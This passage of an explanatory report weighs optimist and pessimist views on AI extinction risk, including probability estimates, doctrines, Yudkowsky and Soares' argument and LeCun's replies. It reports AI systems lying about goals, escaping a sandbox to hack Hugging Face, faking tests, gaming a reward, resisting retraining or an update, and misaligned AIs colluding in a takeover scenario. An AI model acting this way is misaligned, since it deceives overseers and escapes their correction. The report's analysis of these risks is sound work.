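# Optimists and pessimists about AI risk: do they disagree about today's protections or about where AI is heading?

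## What do optimists and pessimists about AI risk believe?

The debate about AI risk is about how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. For years, researchers argued about this mostly among themselves. Then, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Three weeks later, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two other founders of modern AI, said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, in an interview that Forlini published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human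 extinction* (2026).

In this report, a pessimist thinks catastrophe from AI is likely or nearly certain on the present course. An optimist thinks it is unlikely, either because the protections against it work or because people can improve them in time. These protections include safeguards built into AI models, company rules, laws, outside defenders such as security teams, and the practical obstacles between an AI system and serious harm. An optimist can still accept that AI does damage. Hubinger, who puts the risk at a little over 10%, is not clearly an optimist or a pessimist by these definitions, and neither are many others in the debate.

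### Grades of harm and the routes to them

An incident is a failure that people notice and can repair. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a closed test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks something of this kind may come this year or next, such as a worldwide power cut or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. He told the *Guardian* that people would recover and that the shock would bring most world leaders to their senses, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian account of the interview. An existential catastrophe allows no recovery. It means human extinction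 or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future, so it can happen even if billions of people stay alive.

The routes to such harm are called misuse, accident and loss of control. Misuse means that people use AI to harm other people, for example by designing a biological weapon or crippling a power grid. In an accident, a system does damage that nobody wanted, but its operators can still stop it. Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's interests and nobody can correct them or switch them off.

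Recent events are hard to classify as either accidents or loss of control, and people interpret them differently. LeCun told Forlini that the Hugging Face attack was "totally preventable", since "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed" (a sandbox is a closed environment in which developers run untrusted software). According to 444, Hinton compares the summer's agent incidents to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, as a warning about the technology itself.

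Most of the fear is about AI more capable than today's. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work the best humans can do, including learning new tasks and acting on its own. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in all relevant domains, though some writers define it as AI that exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Hubinger admits that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" in a post that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

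### The two ends, and the people between them

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, so their claim is conditional, and they want people to stop before anyone builds it. On *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of the book's website, they object to single probabilities because one number doesn't distinguish someone who thinks the world cannot prevent catastrophe from someone who thinks it can but won't. They also disown the 99.999% that Hinton once attributed to Yudkowsky, calling it "an insane degree of confidence". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, does give a number, 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

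Among the optimists, LeCun regards every estimate as a wild guess but calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees virtually no chance of extinction by 2030. He said of Hinton's figure, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). Hinton replied that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, and that Nvidia has a commercial interest in going fast.

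Others are calm for reasons that have little to do with protections. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that "superintelligence" is "a science-fiction term". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, does not believe that machines are trying to take over, now or any time soon. He grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but writes that he has never seen a careful account of how a hostile one would go on to kill every human.

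Hinton is hard to place, and he objects to being called a doomer. He told reporters in 2026 that some people deny the danger and put extinction at 0%, some prophesy doom at 99%, and reasonable people like himself see a significant chance (News.at, *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*). He spoke of about 10% in 2023 and more than 50% in 2024, then in October 2026 gave 10–20% for extinction over the coming decades. He explained that he meant this last figure to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not as a forecast, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over (凤凰网, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026, a Chinese report of his *Guardian* interview).

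Hinton's time frame has shortened too. He used to think the danger was thirty to fifty years off, then ten to twenty, and now perhaps ten or less, as he told the BBC in September, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). The yearly risk depends on the period as well as the percentage. A 10% risk spread evenly over thirty years comes to about 0.35% a year, while over ten years it comes to about 1%.

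### What the numbers cover

People in the field use the term p(doom) for a person's best guess at the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Some count only human extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

| Who and when | Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | about 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic"; no date | If Anyone Builds It |
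| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of such AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2023 | 70% | "AI doom"; no definition or date | If Anyone Builds It |
| Dan Hendrycks, 2023 | over 80% | p(doom); no date. About 20% two years before | If Anyone Builds It |
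| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no date | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Marcus |
| Geoffrey Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | Extinction in the coming decades | 凤凰网 |
| Yann LeCun, October 2026 | no figure; not worried "at all" | Extinction; no date | Forlini |
| Jensen Huang, 2026 | virtually none | Extinction by 2030 | Geo News |

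The entries in the middle column are not directly comparable. Christiano, who invented one of the main methods for training chatbots and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave figures that apply only if someone builds AI of a certain power. Someone who accepted his 46% and thought such AI had a 50% chance of arriving by some date would put the risk from AI built by then at 23%. Huang and Hinton could both be right, since one is talking about the next few years and the other about decades.

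Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has also given a range of 10–25%, which expressly included deliberate misuse, where an AI system does what a malicious person told it to do. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, includes that range in a list taken from Wikipedia, under the heading of extinction from loss of control over superintelligence. The conditions attached to estimates are easily lost in such a list. It gives Christiano's estimate as an unqualified 50%, although his own 2023 statement put the death of most humans at 20%. Yudkowsky's estimate is listed as more than 95%.

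Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as saying there is a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, disastrously and permanently. He reportedly went further in a Toronto lecture, calling an AI takeover within three years roughly a coin flip if development goes as fast as possible. That figure needs some caution because it comes from a second-hand account, *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, in which Myle advises readers to check the transcript.

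One way to make such forecasts less vague is to fix the event and the date in advance. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that has AI systems, rather than people, forecast defined disasters. The systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. It is hard to know how much weight to give AI forecasters on this subject, but two people quoting those numbers would be talking about the same event and the same date.

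### Dominance, extinction, replacement

Sorting people by what they expect AI to become is more informative than sorting them by their percentage estimates of the risk. Amadori and colleagues distinguish three doctrines. The four writers are not neutral, since two work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and two work for the AI safety company Conjecture.

People who hold the *dominance* doctrine expect superintelligence soon, possibly within a few years. They think AI will take over AI research, so that a small lead grows until no rival can catch up. They expect the leader to then use its advantage to build weapons and defences that let it neutralise every opponent easily. They assume throughout that the leader's own AI will keep obeying it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the standard example.

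Holders of the *extinction* doctrine, such as Yudkowsky, accept most of that picture but reject the assumption about obedience. They expect developers to build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, and humanity to lose control of it permanently. This could happen through a sudden takeover, or through people handing over one function after another until they can no longer take them back.

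The *replacement* doctrine is the mildest. Its adherents, including LeCun, expect AI to do more and more of the work that people do now, faster and more cheaply, while states, markets and the human species carry on. Most expect slower progress, and many argue that today's methods will not lead to AGI without scientific breakthroughs.

According to the paper, the dominance and extinction camps agree about how powerful AI will become but disagree about whether someone will find a way to control it in time. So an "optimist" may be someone who expects superintelligence and trusts that the protections will be ready, or someone who doubts that anything so dangerous is coming. The second kind would have no particular reason for optimism if they turned out to be wrong.

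The scheme's replacement category is broad enough to include both people who foresee a smooth labour market and people who foresee nearly universal unemployment. Based on their essays, Amadori and colleagues also put Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in it, although both predict dramatic progress within a few years. They concede that many experts fit more than one category. Many dominance thinkers give substantial odds to losing control, and some extinction thinkers accept the race between great powers and fear that it will make developers cut corners on safety. The paper also asserts that "virtually all" experts who think superintelligence feasible soon would expect an unaligned one to escape control, but it gives no count. Still, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* takes a similar approach, sorting published estimates by whether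 their holders think external control of AI will be enough, and warns against comparing the figures alone.

Optimism and pessimism, as defined above, concern only the danger of AI, and hope about its benefits is a separate matter. Amodei, who gave the 25% estimate, has also written about AI doubling the human lifespan and curing or preventing most diseases. Hinton foresees a wonderful age of abundance if people handle the risks and share the wealth, but thinks humanity may turn out to have been better off without AI. Marcus takes nearly the opposite view. He dismisses extinction by 2030, but writes that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic may prove one of the worst things humanity has ever done.

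### Present protections or future strain?

LeCun explains his calm by talking about sandboxes that competent engineers could have built properly, while Christiano is alarmed about a superintelligence that nobody has built. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a similar gap between the public and the laboratories: most people find AI modestly useful, while those who work with unreleased models every day are frightened by where it is going. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors split the case for existential risk into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Jordan doubts the first premise, while Aschenbrenner accepts it but expects the second to be false.

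A person could therefore think today's protections are adequate for today's AI and still expect disaster, or think they are poor and not expect one. This leaves open whether optimists and pessimists disagree about how good the protections are now or about what they will have to withstand.

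## Why do some people think catastrophe is close to certain?

The most developed case for near certainty comes from Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Soares, its president. They wrote their book for general readers and put much of the detail in online supplements. Very little of the argument depends on how good today's safeguards are. It depends on four claims:

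1. Training does not let developers choose the goals an AI system ends up with.
2. Most goals conflict with human survival once a system pursues them with enough power.
3. A superintelligence would win that conflict.
4. The first failure would leave nobody to try again.

The claim about training is the easiest to check against existing systems, because only that claim concerns present methods. The claims about conflict and victory concern future machines. The claim about having one try combines a forecast about superintelligence with a judgement about how well engineers understand AI now.

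### What training selects for

Engineers train modern AI models rather than writing out their rules. They start with a network containing a vast number of adjustable values and score its outputs. A procedure called gradient descent then changes every value slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After enough rounds, the model does well on its training tasks, but nobody can tell from the values what it is trying to do, if anything.

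Training of this kind rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. An assistant that cared about its users would score well, but so would one with some stranger aim that pleasing users happened to serve. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution on a page of the book's website, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* Evolution "trained" people to pass on their genes, and prehistoric humans did that well enough, but their descendants invented birth control and birth rates collapsed.

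Both assistants would behave well in ordinary use, so Yudkowsky and Soares look for the difference in unusual situations. Their examples come from 2025 or earlier. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-propagating malware. In an invented scenario, nine out of ten models from several companies showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than accept an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked tests on hard programming tasks, and when one user caught it, it apologised and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions, although it would explain, if asked, that doing so was harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares see this last case as early evidence that a system can know what friendly behaviour is and still not behave that way.

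Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they sound. Anthropic reported that extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit in the released version of Opus 4, though still more common than in earlier models. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against assuming that lessons from current chatbots will carry over to superintelligence, which may work differently. That warning applies to the alarming examples as well as the reassuring ones.

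People who think catastrophe is close to certain give an AI's good behaviour little weight. Some Claude models resist attempts to retrain them to be harmful, which looks like real concern for people. But a system attached to a brittle substitute for harmlessness would resist too, as *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* points out, and a smarter version might satisfy that substitute in a way nobody wanted.

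### Why a near miss would not be enough

A system with odd goals can be dangerous without hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch the system off. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect, because keeping people alive and flourishing is rarely the most efficient way to achieve some other goal.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that an AI trained on so much human writing would care about people at least slightly, and that this would be enough for people to live well. The hope is that if one of the AI's millions of preferences were for "free people getting what they want", even a billionth of the universe's resources might support a pleasant civilisation. Their first objection is that the AI's other preferences would distort this one, much as humans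 who want to preserve nature might still edit out child-killing mosquitoes. Their second is that the phrase has many possible meanings. As illustrations rather than predictions, they suggest that an AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, hold people for ever to the values of the 2020s, or count all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

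On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment to argue against the idea that an AI which acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice, and so would leave people a decent share of the future. They imagine an AI that has absorbed every human value except a preference for novelty. It would steer towards one "best" day, repeated for ever. They do not expect this to happen, since anyone skilled enough to give an AI nearly all human values could probably also stop it from acting before the work was finished.

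They do not think alignment is impossible. *Resources for Chapter 10* defines aligning a superintelligence as getting useful work from it reliably and without causing a catastrophe. They think people could one day build an AI that wants to do what humans mean, so that nobody would have to list every human value. They care even more about building an AI that lets people correct their mistakes, but they expect that willingness to be hard to preserve as the AI becomes more capable. They call it a pipe dream to manage any of this with systems nobody understands while rival developers race each other.

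This part of the argument is persuasive that many possible goals would be bad for people, but less persuasive that training is likely to produce one of them. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good for people, training could easily produce one of those if it selects for them.

### Winning, and having only one try

MIRI's essay *The Problem* supports the claim about victory by arguing that people wrongly imagine skilled humans to be near the top of the possible range of ability. It originally said that once AI can do a task at all, it vastly outstrips humans at it almost immediately. On LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, a critic pointed out that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics and programming. One defender agreed that the wording was exaggerated and suggested a milder claim, that within a handful of years of AI becoming competitive with professionals,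 people usually can no longer compete.

Even if a superintelligence were better than people at every task, it would not follow that it could kill everyone. Marcus objects that he has never seen a careful account of how it would do so. Yudkowsky and Soares devote one of their book's three parts to a story about an AI called Sable, but they can offer it only as one way things might go. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: whether a misaligned AI would succeed, how hard alignment is, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

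Even so, some critics concede much of the claim. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher who doubts the book's scenario accepts that AI will probably become deeply integrated into infrastructure. He thinks that if all those systems then turned malicious at once, they could do damage "quite possibly up to an extinction level event". He disagrees with the book about whether people would see the danger coming.

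Yudkowsky and Soares think that foreseeing the danger isn't enough. They divide the future into Before, when no AI is strong enough to kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when one is. Researchers need methods that work After, but they can test them only Before. An online supplement, which a participant reproduces in the same discussion, compares this with making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job, so you would learn little from his good conduct there about what he would do with an army.

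Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it had a real chance to take over. They would then need a theory of how its mind works to know whether the trick had worked and whether a more capable successor would react the same way. The supplement compares the task to designing space probes, which engineers cannot fully test on Earth. Engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, but they rely on well-tested theories, which AI researchers lack.

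The alignment researcher replies that there will be many Bobs. AI systems will do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then a manager's, gaining power at each stage. The disaster would come as a surprise only if every one of them hid its intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. He grants that people might explain the failures away, but says humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

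Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradual progress wouldn't make AI much safer. They compare it to raising dragons that will one day be able to burn down your city, where it doesn't much matter whether the dragons take a day or a decade to mature. A defender of *The Problem* made the same argument more precise. If two dozen things change between the period when failure is survivable and the period when it is fatal, researchers might see early signs of twelve and imagine another six in advance. They would still miss six, so solving the other eighteen would not be enough.

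This reply shows that testing can never remove all the risk, but not that the untested part will probably fail. A critic in the same discussion observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The differences that matter between Before and After are those that would make a safety method fail. The most worrying is that an AI might behave well Before because it is too weak to win, in which case its good behaviour would be poor evidence about After. If AIs do not deceive people in this way, ordinary testing is far more informative. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn something useful from earlier failures.

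The essay *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that every plan has to rely on some untested generalisation, so researchers should find ways to make each untested step much smaller.

### Certain if built

The claim in the book's title is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that today's techniques are inadequate, so their full claim is that catastrophe follows if somebody builds it with anything like present methods.

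This is also different from a claim about confidence. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had reviewed the book, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone would die, not that every reader should be more than 90% sure of it. How sure to be depends on the strength of the evidence, and a reader could find the argument convincing while leaving plenty of room for error.

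To turn the conditional claim into a forecast, we also need the probability that people will build superintelligence with present methods. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 98% if this happens. If they think there is a 10% chance that people will build it this way by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2060, the same view of alignment implies a risk from this route of about 10% by 2030 and 88% by 2060.

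Several other conditions must hold before the conditional claim becomes a forecast of catastrophe. Superintelligence has to be possible within the period, developers have to reach it using methods like today's rather than ones they understand much better, and nobody must have stopped them. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning to stop them. If they succeeded, people would survive and the conditional claim could still be correct. The four claims also don't include a date, so an argument that catastrophe is likely by 2030 needs separate evidence about how soon such systems will arrive.

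### Yampolskiy's perpetual motion machine

Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.99%, argues in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* that people cannot control a superintelligence indefinitely. He compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. Developers may keep the next few models safe, but AI systems will keep improving and facing new situations and hostile users, and the safeguards would have to work every time. He is more pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a mature science of AI could eventually solve the problem, because if Yampolskiy is right, more research would only postpone the failure.

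The comparison is too strong. Physicists can reject any design for a perpetual motion machine without looking at it because the laws of thermodynamics rule them all out, but nobody has found a law of that kind about AI. Yampolskiy relies instead on limits to what people can explain, predict and verify about a system more intelligent than they are. Those limits may well rule out a guarantee of safety, but many individual cases can be manageable even when a general method is impossible. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop, yet programmers still write many that they can prove will stop.

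Even without a guarantee of safety, failure becomes practically certain only if the yearly risk stays high enough for long enough to add up. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would stay below 2% however long people waited. Yampolskiy can fairly reply that a hostile superintelligence, unlike a random accident, would search for weak points. That is a good reason to doubt that the risk would fall so neatly, but it depends on how capable future systems and their safeguards will be, which a proof that guarantees are impossible cannot establish.

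### Does the theory predict anything?

One of the sharpest attacks on the book is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and hopes to automate most work. They have a commercial interest in the outcome, and they begin by acknowledging that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, and say they cannot find one. They do not demand an example of a murderous superintelligence.

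Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour could come from many motives. Barnett and his co-founders think this answer would justify suspecting anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

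The cookie example is less damaging than it looks. People trust colleagues partly because they have long experience of other humans, who share most of their basic motives. The two sides disagree about whether AI systems share those motives, so it cannot be taken for granted that they do.

The complaint about evidence is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the bad behaviour of 2025 is just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. If bad behaviour makes the theory more likely, its absence has to make the theory less likely, at least slightly. How much depends on how surprising good behaviour would be if the theory were true. For example, a reader who is 80% confident in alien drives might think a mostly helpful chatbot had an 80% chance of appearing if the theory is right and a 95% chance if it is wrong. Seeing one should then lower their confidence to about 77%. These numbers are only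 an illustration, but they show how someone could treat the evidence consistently and hardly change their mind. But Yudkowsky and Soares never commit to numbers like these in advance, so it is hard to tell whether they have updated slightly or not at all.

Their defenders add that a theory can only be tested against a rival that predicts something different. Pessimists who expected general, independently acting AI made predictions that distinguished them from people who thought it impossible, but few that distinguished them from optimists who expected the same technology and thought it would turn out well. This description is fair, but it leaves the theory untested on the point that matters most here, which is whether the technology would turn out well. The report later discusses what observations could refute the theory.

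Barnett and his co-founders also argue that the examples of misbehaviour resemble human behaviour. Hitler was a person, so a chatbot that praises him is not showing an alien mind. That may be right, but a superintelligence with familiar human vices could be a disaster too. They reply that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to them. But they would need to show that AIs will be morally similar to humans. Some of the niceness of today's models may come from starting out with human patterns of reasoning. In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, simonskade suggests that this starting point may matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting results.

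Finally, the Mechanize founders point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, found problems and fixed them. This is evidence that releasing and fixing models works when they are too weak to resist correction. The founders expect later systems to go through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they are hard to switch off but unable to take over the world. If that stage lasts years, people will have many chances to correct mistakes, although systems that learn to conceal their aims during it will seem more controllable than they are.

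### Evolution and counting

Older objections concern the comparison between AI training and evolution. Some pessimists used this comparison to predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in capability. Evolution produced brains that learn, and human abilities then advanced much faster than natural selection. Similarly, they argued, training might create an inner process that improves faster than training itself. Quintin Pope rejected this inference in 2023 in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

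Barnett and his co-founders raise a related objection to the claim about goals. Natural selection could change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent controls behaviour far more finely because it adjusts the whole network that produces it. They think this is closer to the way a brain learns, as when a child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest almost certainly comes to condemn it too.

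This weakens the analogy considerably, but it doesn't establish that training instils the intended goals, because developers score a model's behaviour and cannot directly score its goals. Children also have social instincts that nobody has to train into them. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes a comparison somewhere in between. Breeders, unlike nature, choose the traits they want. They have produced many friendly dogs, but also quite a few with health problems that no breeder intended.

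In 2024 Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, attacked a different argument. It says roughly that only a few of the goals that would lead a system to behave well in training are safe, so a trained system probably has an unsafe one. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. For any set of training examples, far more rules fit the examples and produce nonsense elsewhere than fit them and keep working. Yet networks regularly find rules that work on new examples, so training evidently does not pick at random from all the rules that fit.

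Defenders of counting can answer that each possibility should be weighted by how likely training is to produce it. Simple rules that work generally then get most of the weight, and the absurd conclusion no longer follows. But the result then depends on whether training is more likely to produce safe goals than unsafe ones, and we can't learn that by counting. Yudkowsky and Soares also use counting when they write that most goals behind friendly role-play would end badly, so Belrose and Pope's objection applies to that passage too. It doesn't affect their evidence from actual misbehaviour or their argument about having only one try.

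### High risk without near certainty

A person can find each of the four claims plausible without being close to certain of the conclusion. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. At 80% each, it is about 41%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, someone would need to be almost 99% sure of each claim.

Pessimists have two good replies. The first is that the claims support each other, so judging each one in isolation and then multiplying would be a mistake. Someone who has already granted that a superintelligence exists and wants something incompatible with human survival might reasonably put its chance of winning very high. The second is that optimists also rely on several things going as expected. Their plans often need AI to develop slowly, companies to notice the warning signs, and safety research to succeed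 in time. The reviewer known as Bentham's Bulldog wrote that the difficulty of forecasting AI counts against extreme confidence in either direction. The reply to him was that he is himself more confident of a good outcome than the average expert.

The arithmetic doesn't determine which numbers to use, but it shows how much confidence a forecast of near-certain catastrophe requires. Several people who are very worried about AI have more specific reasons for not thinking catastrophe is nearly certain.

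A critic of *The Problem* thinks there may be several years in which AI is roughly as good as humans at programming, research and other remote work, but not vastly better. During those years, people could study these systems, see how serious the danger was, and use the systems for safety research. The critic estimates that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. That would reduce a risk of 90% to 30%, which is still appalling. The critic would have preferred an essay arguing that AI is extremely dangerous and that human survival is uncertain.

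Strange goals might also be safe enough in practice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks AI systems with alien motives might still behave reliably enough outside the conditions of their training. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such systems to turn down chances to seize power, and he shares their alarm that anyone might need to try. If developers do rely on early systems in this way, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

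One of the essay's defenders considers such hopes long shots, and thinks the people who count on a useful window of time are too sure of what it will look like. The critic doesn't accept that doom is the default. Both agree that the outcome depends on what people do with AI that is nearly as capable as they are, though such systems may leave people very little time to act.

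## Why do others think the danger can be kept in check?

Optimists who have answered the argument that disaster is nearly certain mostly reject its claim that people will get only one try. They expect AI to become more capable, or to spread into important work, slowly enough for people to notice and fix failures in time. Few rely mainly on today's protections.

### Jet engines

LeCun gave the fullest version of his argument in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He expects researchers to first build something about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot, then add and correct guardrails as they make the machines more intelligent. People who fear AI, he said, imagine instead that somebody will discover the secret of superintelligence, switch on a machine and immediately lose control of it.

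LeCun compares AI to the jet engine. Engineers made turbojets safe by adjusting the designs for decades, without discovering a general principle of safety, until airliners with only two engines could fly halfway round the world. A better engine is also a safer one, and LeCun thinks the same holds for AI, so he sees no need for a separate effort to make it safe. He grants that some guardrails will be wrong and that AI systems will sometimes do things nobody expected, but he expects people to fix these problems. He calls it "ridiculous" to think that getting the design slightly wrong would kill everyone.

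LeCun also made this comparison in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview to which the editor added a note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that AI failures may not be correctable in the way plane crashes are. After a crash, investigators can study the wreckage and ground the rest of the fleet, and the engines do not resist. Pessimists fear an AI failure that kills everyone who could investigate it, or one in which the systems stop anyone from shutting them down. LeCun's argument therefore depends on the early failures coming from systems too weak to do either.

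That would be a fair assumption if AI reached cat-level intelligence before it became dangerous, but so far it has not developed in that order. LeCun himself points out that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, while nobody can buy a domestic robot. A system could become very good at breaking into computers long before it understood the physical world as well as a cat does.

How long engineers will have to make corrections is also uncertain. In 2024 LeCun thought human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of another of his talks, he thought it could arrive within five to ten years, probably through designs unlike today's. Engineers can revise software faster than an engine, but five years would still be little time to repeat what aviation did over decades.

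LeCun is confident that there is time because he has a low opinion of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's chatbots. In September 2026 he told students in Paris that LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). He made an exception in a speech to the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), saying that these models can invent new things "a little bit" in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results automatically. He thinks AI can improve itself in those two fields but hardly at all elsewhere.

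This exception may matter more than LeCun allows. AI researchers spend much of their time writing and testing code, so systems that improved only at coding could still speed up the search for the new designs he thinks are missing.

LeCun's argument barely relies on existing protections. He told Fridman that the critics are right about LLMs, which "are not controllable". He puts his trust in a future kind of AI that would choose each answer by optimising an objective with built-in guardrails. One guardrail would be to obey humans, and another would be to disobey them if obeying meant hurting other people. Nobody has yet built such a system at anything near human level. LeCun accepts that writing the objective correctly is also hard. For example, one AI agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle for ever, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race.

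### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun does not expect every developer to succeed, but he expects better-behaved systems to stop any AI that goes rogue, as police stop criminals. Suppose a hostile government's AI tries to persuade every American to vote a certain way. He says it would never reach the voters because it would first have to get past their own AI assistants, which would be at least as smart and would treat it like spam.

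This works only if nobody is far ahead. LeCun argues that breakthroughs spread quickly because engineers change jobs and rivals invest once they know something is possible. Others reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, within three months. LeCun also wants developers to publish their models so that well-meaning people stay ahead. At the UN, he compared restricting access to AI with restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

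When LeCun made this case to TIME in January 2024, the interviewer objected that police and armies can keep order because they have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if everyone had powerful AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere. Asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to them than AI. Even if that was true, it does not show that defenders would win. He also cited a RAND Corporation report that found the models of the day did not help in planning biological attacks, but added that "future systems are a different story".

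A three-month lead is harmless if AI improves slowly, but if AI were improving itself, the leader might do a great deal in that time.

Another difficulty is that LeCun's AI police would work only if somebody had solved alignment well enough to trust them. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI automates AI research and superintelligence follows within a few years. In the worst ending, China and the United States each rely on a misaligned AI to defend them against the other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. The group accepts that defence might work if only some systems were misaligned.

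LeCun thinks keeping AI under control will be easy, since people will build it to be submissive and nobody would buy AI that isn't. He argues that the desire to dominate evolved in social species such as chimpanzees and wolves, and that orangutans, which are solitary and nearly as smart as humans, lack it. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically brings ambition. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on that claim, since their argument about resources and off switches applies whether or not a system enjoys being in charge.

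### AI as normal technology

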